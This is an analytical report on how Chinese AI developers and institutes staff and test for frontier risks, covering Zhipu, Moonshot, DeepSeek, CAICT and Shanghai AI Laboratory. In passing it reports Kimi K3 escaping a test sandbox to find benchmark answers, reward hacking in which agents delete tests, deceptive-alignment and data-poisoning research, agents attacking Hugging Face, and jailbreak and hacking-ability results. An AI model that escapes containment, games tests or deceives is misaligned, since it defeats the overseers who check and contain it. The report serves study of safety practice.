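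TC260, the committee behind the national standard, published a guide to AI emergencies in September 2025 that comes closer to addressing staffing. It advises companies that offer AI services to form incident response teams, hold drills, keep their test libraries current and report serious incidents to regulators. It sorts incidents into content security, data security and cyberattacks. A chatbot that teaches hacking counts as a content-security incident, so a content reviewer may well be the first person to deal with it. Concordia AI found no mention in the guide of other dangerous misuse or of loss of control.

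TC260 has dealt with catastrophic risks in a separate series of documents, the AI Safety Governance Framework, including version 2.0 from September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment stresses that version 2.0 isn't binding, but it matters because the CAC guided the project, and it may preview future standards.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed on 14 September 2026. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace and that people may fail to predict or control where this leads. The framework includes preventing loss of control among its five principles and adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents. The framework is much more direct than anything in the 2024 pledge, although the same committee's national standard no longer mentions frontier risk.

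Version 3.0 is also guidance, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said on state television that regulators could use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) carries the text). A developer that expected this would want staff who could assess its models against the framework. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft the framework, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks, as 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported. In the same report, an official from the CAC's technical centre said that tests were still missing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety filters. Existing compliance and security teams could run all of these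 tests.

The government issued binding AI rules in 2026, including one on companion apps. It bans virtual partners and family members for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. MiniMax, which runs the companion app Xingye, has to assign people to comply with it. They will check users' ages and conversations, which is much closer to content moderation than to work on frontier risk. In October 2026, a general AI law existed only as experts' drafts.

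Staffing at developers may change without a new law. In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan for 24 current and future AI standards, including proposed standards on loss of control, alignment and agent safety. GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, but it already shapes content-security staffing. A standard on loss of control would create jobs in the same way if the CAC made it part of the filing.

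## Catastrophic-risk work at Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and at outside institutes

The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, quoted in the translation newsletter ChinAI (2026), said that China's regulation of frontier AI depends mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the government in time. Without a legal duty, each developer decides whether to employ anyone to test its models for dangerous abilities and how much to publish about the results.

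### Zhipu's Safety Center

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the survey for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety index. It named one technical safety team, the Safety Center, with more than ten full-time technical staff. The institute asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. Zhipu described the team's work as product safety and listed jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and an "online safety controller".

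A compliance team needs much the same tools. A classifier that flags incitement to separatism works the same way as one that flags requests for nerve agents, and the same engineers can train both. The Safety Center is therefore fairly good evidence that content security and frontier risk overlap at Zhipu. However, the company didn't mention filings or keyword libraries, and about ten people would be a small team to handle those as well.

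Another of Zhipu's answers points to work that a content-security team wouldn't normally do. Before releasing its latest model, Zhipu trained a version to be good at dangerous tasks in one area, which the survey calls "deceptive alignment / autonomy". Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well during training or testing but has other aims. Training a model for dangerous tasks gives developers an idea of how much harm it could do if someone misused it. This matters especially for a company that publishes its weights, because anyone who downloads them can do the same training. Zhipu didn't report any such tests for biological, chemical or cyber risks.

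When the institute's researchers reviewed Zhipu's GLM-5, they nevertheless found no mention of tests for scheming or autonomous AI research. The model's technical report gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software, but presents it as a measure of ability rather than risk. Zhipu seems to have done at least some safety testing that it didn't publish, but the ticked box in the survey doesn't show how thorough that testing was or what it found.

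Zhipu also told the institute that it has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control. It said it hasn't published the plan because the field is changing fast and the solutions are uncertain. It also reported that it had held an emergency drill in the past year, could replace a deployed model with an earlier version within 12 hours, and had contacts at government agencies for urgent cases. A compliance team could help with these emergency measures, since it already has to remove prohibited content quickly and report it.

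### Zhipu's promise to investors

In July 2026 Zhipu raised about HK$31.4 billion, after costs, by selling new shares. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) allocates about 55% of the money (about HK$17.3 billion) to research and development. Safety research, including "super-alignment" and mechanistic interpretability, was one of four main goals Zhipu named for its models. The other three, which would make the models more capable, were completing tasks of more than ten thousand steps, running groups of agents around the clock, and having AI write its own code and train other models.

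Super-alignment is the attempt to keep AI systems acting as people intend even when they are more capable than the people checking them. Ordinary alignment training needs someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one, as an annotator does with a joke about a province. This fails if a model writes a program too long and complicated for any annotator to follow. Researchers then need other ways to check it, such as training models to find faults in each other's work.

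Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the calculations inside a model. A researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model gives an answer it could recognise as false. A reliable pattern could reveal deception that isn't visible in the text. Content-security staff judge what a model writes, so few of them would have the training for this research.

Zhipu also plans to hire more researchers, especially in alignment, which it described as needing people from several disciplines. It set no separate sum for alignment or safety. Even 1% of the research money would be about HK$173 million, enough to expand a team of ten considerably, but the plan doesn't require Zhipu to spend that much.

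Zhipu expects to use all the money by the end of 2027 and doesn't appear to have published any results from this safety research yet. By the end of June 2026, it had spent the HK$3.4 billion it set aside for research when it first listed in Hong Kong, but its account of that spending gives no figure for safety either. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* described the earlier listing documents from Zhipu and MiniMax as a welcome new source of information about how Chinese developers present their safety work. Such documents are better evidence of what a company intends than of what its staff have done.

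### Moonshot's cuts to hacking data

Moonshot has published less about its safety staff, but it has made a more concrete change to a model. It released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's CAISI examined the model before 27 July in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

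One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's computer network. The attack begins with reconnaissance and ends with data theft, and the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, Forkast reported, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive work. Moonshot still published the weights. In August, K3 drew more scrutiny after it escaped a test sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, and searched online for a benchmark's answers.

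*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from both the training data and the reinforcement learning environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. In these environments, a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Moonshot kept the material that teaches general coding.

The company compared the resulting model with a similar one trained without the cuts. Its in-house test measures whether models can find and exploit real software vulnerabilities. The table includes two other scores from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

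| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. One reason the cuts didn't have a larger effect may be that general coding skill is useful for hacking. Another is that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so cuts to the later training wouldn't erase what K3 had already learned.

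Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own count it succeeded, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, while the uncut version would have scored above it. This aim works somewhat like a threshold, but competitors can raise it. If DeepSeek releases a model with stronger cyber capabilities, Moonshot can release an equally capable one without breaking its rule.

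Unlike a filter on Moonshot's servers, the cuts carry over to downloaded copies, although a skilled attacker could still retrain the model on hacking material. The cuts may also make the model less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), four specialists' accounts of recent events in Chinese AI, describes an example. When OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the defenders used GLM-5.2 after an American model had refused to help.

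China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before Moonshot's announcement, so the company may also have had a legal reason to be careful. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that help find vulnerabilities.

Neither Baptista nor Constantin identifies the people who made the cuts. Some of the work resembles the political filtering that every Chinese developer has to do, and the same keyword searches and classifiers could find much of the hacking material. But deciding which programming examples to keep requires security expertise, and only the engineers who run the training could change its environments. Model engineers most likely led the work, perhaps with tools from the compliance team.

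### DeepSeek's silence in 2026

DeepSeek's safety evaluation of R1, published with its 2025 paper in *Nature*, mostly tested ordinary safeguards, including the filter that stopped most jailbreaks. It didn't establish how much R1 could help a skilled attacker who had removed the filter.

The Future of Life Institute found no mention of evaluations of DeepSeek's V4 for cyber risk, autonomous AI research or scheming. DeepSeek also didn't answer the institute's survey. It may have run such tests privately, and it has advertised for engineers who can find and exploit vulnerabilities, a skill useful for cyber-risk tests.

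DeepSeek has been more open about the narrower problem of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents. This is a small-scale control problem, similar to K3's search for benchmark answers. DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to fix it, because nobody wants to buy an agent that fakes its results. The staff who train the agents are better placed to do this than people who review political answers.

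Outsiders have published more about the hacking ability of DeepSeek's models than DeepSeek has. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes UK AISI's results on the same simulated network attack. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older, while GLM-5.2 got as far as the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. The later score for V4.1-Flash comes from Moonshot, a direct competitor of DeepSeek.

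### What the safety grades measure

The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine developers on evidence it collected up to 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect Zhipu's later share sale. It didn't grade Moonshot. The table shows the grades for the three Chinese companies and for Anthropic, which did best overall.

| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
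| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Governance | F | D- | F | B |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |

All three Chinese companies did best on current harms, an area that includes tests for harmful answers, privacy protection and watermarking of AI-generated content. This work overlaps with the duties of a Chinese compliance team. All three companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities. The reviewers thought the ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than independent leadership on safety.

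A company could get an F for risk assessment because it ran no tests or because it kept the results private. Zhipu's survey answer about deceptive alignment suggests that it has done some unpublished work. Its grade depends on reviewers' judgement as well as on what it discloses. Zhipu received credit in the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's index for sharing more about its risk assessments, but its overall grade has since fallen from D to D-, and DeepSeek's has fallen from D to F.

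Some gaps are industry-wide. None of the nine companies had run a trial measuring how much the model under review helped people carry out a dangerous task. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed overall.

Alibaba came closest to describing how it divides safety work. The institute credited it with a two-layer strategy, in which the Qwen team works on the model and Alibaba's security team provides a second layer. Reviewers also gave Alibaba and Zhipu slightly higher grades for having dedicated safety teams. The two-layer strategy fits with Alibaba's other work, which includes selling filters and building the Qwen3Guard classifier, but a security team at a company this large may spend most of its time on fraud and prohibited content rather than catastrophic risk.

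Conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 suggest that part of the gap is a real lack of work. Graylin and colleagues report that China's leading developers generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. People close to the regulators still understood anquan mainly as security and control of information. Developers gave little priority to loss of control, although some research institutes were paying more attention to it.

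Several people at the conference argued that American chip restrictions make matters worse by leaving developers less computing power for safety tests. Such tests do use computing power. Moonshot, for example, had to train a second version of K3.1 Pro to measure the effect of its cuts. But Chinese companies have an interest in looser restrictions, and a company with more chips might use them all to train a bigger model.

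### CAICT's tests of coding models

In July 2025 CAICT, the state institute behind the industry's safety pledge, tested 15 open Chinese coding models for one kind of catastrophic risk. Nine were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes the full results, which came out that November.

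The most worrying results came when the testers described a program in words and asked the models to write it. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced jailbreaks. In another test, the models were told to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, and they resisted only 53.7% of the time.

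CAICT went beyond a normal refusal test by checking whether the code worked. A content reviewer could count refusals, but testing the code takes a programmer and a safe place to run it. The results don't show how a model would perform in a long attack on a real network, and all the models tested are more than a year old.

Most of the published results don't name the model, as ChinAI points out. Customers therefore can't use them to choose a safer product, and a company with a high-risk model faces little public pressure to fix it. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. Registration is voluntary, so companies that expect bad results can stay out, although CAICT can test any model with downloadable weights without the company's permission.

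CAICT's report acknowledges that Chinese evaluations mostly check whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. CAICT gave loss of control medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term, though very severe. Concordia AI was surprised that the report didn't discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, since CAICT's president had stressed their importance.

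CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, showed the same emphasis when they tested DeepSeek-R1. They found sensitive material in 6% of its reasoning processes and called this a new type of content-security risk. Researchers who worry about loss of control also read models' reasoning, but they look for plans to deceive or disobey. The two groups could share software for collecting and searching the text, though they would need different people to interpret it.

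### Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-supported institute that also builds its own models, tests for a much wider range of catastrophic risks. With Concordia AI, it published a framework in 2025 that covers seven:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research without adequate human control
- deception and scheming
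- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

For these risks, the framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable dangers. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control how people use the model. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should stop its development, release or both. In the first round of tests, all recent leading models were in the green or yellow zones.

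This is much closer to the thresholds in the Seoul commitments than to the national standard's 31 content risks, and it requires different work. For cyberattacks, the laboratory and two partners built PACEbench, a set of simulated networks in which a model has to find the vulnerable machines, combine several attacks and get past real defences. In tests of seven leading models reported in late 2025, some solved simple cases, but none got past the defences. The 2026 results for Kimi K3 show that hacking ability has grown quickly since then.

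The laboratory has since added experiments on agents that expand their own memory and tools, and it now monitors agents on a social network built for them. Its researchers found that corrupting 1–5% of a model's training data could make the model dishonest about unrelated subjects.

Graylin and colleagues consider the laboratory perhaps China's most technically capable evaluator of frontier models, largely because it trains large models itself. But this creates a conflict of interest, because it may have to evaluate its competitors' models. The researchers also found little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's unreleased model or that its results affect regulatory approval. Other institutes, including Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a group at Tsinghua University, focus more on which risks to test for and what the standards should be.

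Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares models across companies. Its risk index combines how capable a model is in a dangerous area with how well its safeguards work, so a very capable model with strong safeguards can score lower than a weaker model with none. In the platform's first year-long comparison, published in late 2025, the highest index reached by any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. The risk indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early in the year and then fell, including for cyberattacks.

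In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is the pattern to expect if Chinese developers rely on content-security staff and tools, which are better suited to blocking bad requests than to studying a model's own aims. But the pattern isn't specific to China, since companies everywhere have strong reasons to improve refusals.

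Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July. By August, Concordia AI was reporting that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from changes to the tests between versions, but the increase is also consistent with the rapid improvement in hacking that Moonshot measured.

### Which skills carry over from content security

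The table compares what a typical content-security team could contribute to the main kinds of frontier-risk work with the additional expertise that work requires.

| Task | Useful skills and tools | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing refusals | Question banks, jailbreak prompts, grading rules | Experts who can tell whether a dangerous answer would work |
| Removing dangerous training data | Keyword searches, classifiers, spot checks | Biologists or security engineers to decide what to remove |
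| Measuring hacking ability | Records and grading procedures | Simulated networks and people who can write attacks |
| Monitoring agents | Alerts, logs, incident procedures | Engineers who can reconstruct what an agent did |
| Studying deception | Software for searching a model's reasoning | Alignment and interpretability researchers |

Even refusal tests need a stricter standard for catastrophic risks than for political content. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions meets the Chinese standard, and an occasional bad political answer may do little damage. But a 95% refusal rate offers little protection against someone seeking instructions that could kill thousands of people, because they can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give them about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

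Frontier-risk testers look for the most harmful thing a model can do, whereas content reviewers sample ordinary answers to find out how it usually behaves. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in only one of ten attempts, but that success matters most because a real attacker could run the model ten times.

The careful record-keeping required by Chinese standards may be more useful than it looks, because it could at least let a team trace where a bad example came from. Shanghai AI Laboratory's finding on corrupted data suggests that even a small share of bad examples can matter, although deliberate corruption differs from an annotator's mistakes.

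Access is a larger obstacle than record-keeping. Researchers need a model's weights, and often copies saved during training, to study how it works internally, but many content reviewers see only its answers. An outside institute can study an open model this way once it is released, but by then it is too late to keep the weights private. If the developer employs its own researchers for this work, they can do it earlier.

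They also need enough influence to delay a launch. A compliance team can point out that the CAC will keep a model offline if it fails the political questions. Staff worried about hacking have no comparable test, so they depend on managers who will accept a less capable model, as Moonshot's did in October.
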